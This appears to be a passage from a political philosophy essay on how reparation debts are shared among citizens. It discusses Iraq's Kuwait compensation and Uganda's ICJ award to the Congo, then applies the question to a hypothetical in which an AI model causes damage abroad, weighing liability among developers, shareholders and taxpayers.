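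Neither Stilz's theory nor Pasternak's supports charging Iraqis for this while Saddam ruled, because his government did not secure their rights and most of them could not freely take part in it. Pasternak's theory might support it after 2005, when Iraqis began to elect governments, but only if people who take part in a state also take on its old debts. That rule is normal for loans but harder to accept for a dictator's war, since nobody in Iraq gained anything lasting from it.

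Kuwaitis and foreign workers had not chosen the war either, and they would have borne the whole loss if Iraqis had paid nothing. The Security Council had told the Secretary-General to consider the needs of Iraq's people and economy when proposing the share. It lowered the share in 2000 to meet humanitarian needs, and the Commission later suspended payments, with Kuwait's support, while Iraq fought the Islamic State group. Sharing the loss was fairer than making either population bear all of it. But 30 per cent was a very heavy charge on a poor population under sanctions, and starting with the later, lower rates would have been easier to defend.

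### What Uganda could afford

In 2005 the International Court of Justice found that Uganda had unlawfully invaded and occupied part of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The two governments could not agree on compensation. According to a declaration by Judge Peter Tomka, Uganda offered $25.5 million and later about $37 million, while the Congo eventually asked the court for more than $11.3 billion.

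In February 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay $325 million in five yearly instalments of $65 million. Ventura, in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, points out that this was only about 3 per cent of the claim, and that the court did not explain exactly how it had arrived at its figures. Tomka thought the sum did not reflect the scale of the damage, and calculated that inflation could reduce the value of the instalments by up to $39 million.

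Uganda argued that international law forbids an award that exceeds a state's means. The Congo replied that the amount should depend only on the injury. The court noted that the earlier Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had asked whether compensation should take account of a state's ability to meet its people's basic needs. The court did not have to answer that question because it found that Uganda could afford the $325 million award, which came to about $7 per Ugandan. It could hardly have avoided the question if it had awarded the full claim, which came to about $240 per Ugandan, or roughly a quarter of the country's yearly output.

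Uganda called the judgment "unfair and wrong" and, according to The Conversation, insisted that it could not pay. But it made the first payment on time, and KT Press (2026), a Rwandan news site, reported in June 2026 that Uganda had paid about $260 million.

Little of this has reached the victims. Justice Info's *The scandal of victims' funds in DRC* reports that the Congolese fund responsible had paid out only $28 million of the first $195 million, some of it to fraudulent or fictitious claimants. A former justice minister was convicted, and the fund's interim coordinator went on trial. According to allAfrica's *Le gouvernement alloue 30 millions USD à chacune des quatre provinces concernées* (2026), the government allotted $30 million to each of four provinces in November 2026 for collective projects, which communities must propose before the money is released.

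Taxpayers who had no part in a wrong can fairly be asked to give something up for its victims, but they have a legitimate complaint if officials in the victims' country keep the money. Their state should then pay the victims directly or through an independent fund, because the officials' theft does not weaken the victims' claim.

### A public that is worried about AI

Nobody voted for the companies that lead AI development in the United States, and many Americans dislike the direction they are taking. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that included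 removing regulations it considered a hindrance to the industry.

According to these polls, Americans did not share an aim of building AI quickly with few rules, so David Miller's first model fits poorly. His second model fits better, because voters could influence the government and many people used AI at work or held shares in technology companies through their pensions. But the biggest gains went to a small group that also had far more influence over policy than an ordinary voter. Unlike the dissenting factory workers, who had an equal vote and an equal share of the profits, a worried cashier with no savings received a smaller share of the gains and had, in practice, less influence over policy.

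Pasternak holds that a citizen who willingly takes part in the state shares in its debts, even if she would have voted for stricter rules. Stilz would reach the same result. The objection that her theory covers only excusable acts is weaker here than it was for the invasion of Iraq, because misjudging an uncertain new danger can be an honest mistake. But a government that ignored repeated warnings from its own safety staff would not have that excuse.

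Polls are also weak evidence of refusal. People can worry about a technology and still use it every day, and they can want more safety rules without demanding that it be stopped. If public disapproval cancelled the debt, a government could impose unpopular risks on foreigners without owing them compensation. Nearly everyone would also disapprove after a disaster. Polls are more useful as evidence about the government, because they show that officials who left developers largely unregulated could not claim that the public had demanded it.

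Whether citizens supported a risky industry and gained from it also affects how the government should divide the bill. For example, people who wanted stricter rules for AI and gained little from it have a good argument for paying less than investors, but a weaker one for paying nothing if that means a hospital harmed abroad goes without compensation.

### A source state without free elections

Public enthusiasm for AI also would not show that citizens have agreed to how their government supervises AI companies. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But Chinese citizens cannot vote the Communist Party out, and public criticism of its policies can be dangerous.

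If a Chinese model did serious damage abroad because of careless supervision, China would owe full reparation, just as a democracy would. Pasternak's theory implies that most Chinese citizens should not bear the cost. An affected state can seldom ensure this, because it doesn't control how China raises the money. It could press for payment from the developer, state-owned companies or the government's foreign investments, so that the money would come less directly from the health budget. But a government determined to protect those assets could raise taxes instead.

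Letting undemocratic states off entirely would be worse, because it would reward governments for denying their people a vote, and developers might move to such states to avoid the cost of liability. A better rule would keep the debt the same but cap yearly payments at a level that leaves enough for basic services, as Iraq's cap eventually did. Foreign victims would then wait longer for their money, which is one reason to insist on insurance before anything goes wrong.

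### Charging developers and shareholders first

Collins argues that the cost of a state's duty should, as far as possible, be divided according to the reasons the state has that duty. If the state owes compensation because a company created a danger for profit and officials failed to stop it, the company should pay before the public does. The operator-first treaties set the same order, though the reason for it in this argument is fairness to taxpayers as well as speed for victims.

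Suppose a developer's model does 100 billion dollars of damage abroad after careless supervision. The developer's assets and insurance cover 70 billion, leaving its shareholders with nothing, and an industry fund covers another 10 billion. The source state must pay the remaining 20 billion. Pasternak (2011), in *Sharing the costs of political injustices*, contrasts dividing such a cost equally among citizens with dividing it according to each citizen's connection with the policy. Divided equally among 100 million households, the 20 billion comes to 200 dollars each. If the poorer half pay nothing, the rest pay an average of 400 dollars.

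Equal payments are simple, and nobody has to investigate who supported what. But 200 dollars may be a week's food for one household and a small fraction of what another gained from AI stocks. An extra tax on capital gains or high incomes would match payments to benefits more closely, also without requiring anyone to prove their opinions. The state should also avoid borrowing the whole sum for thirty years, because that would shift the cost to people who are now children.

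It is fair to charge shareholders because they chose the investment and would have kept the profits. Charging the developer also reaches its foreign investors, whom the source state might find hard to tax. But limited liability protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, and an investor who sold their shares a year before the accident keeps the whole gain. A levy on developers while they are profitable would reach some of those earlier investors. Ordinary people would still bear part of the cost through pension funds and higher prices for AI services.

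The public should pay what remains after the developer has paid if the state's own carelessness caused the harm, if the state had promised by treaty to cover the shortfall, or if it had capped the developer's liability to help the industry grow. In each case the government made a choice that increased the danger to foreigners or left them relying on its promise. If the state did none of these things, taxpayers do not owe the remainder. Foreign victims could then ask at most for a share of what the country gained from the risk, and the state should take that share first from those who gained most.
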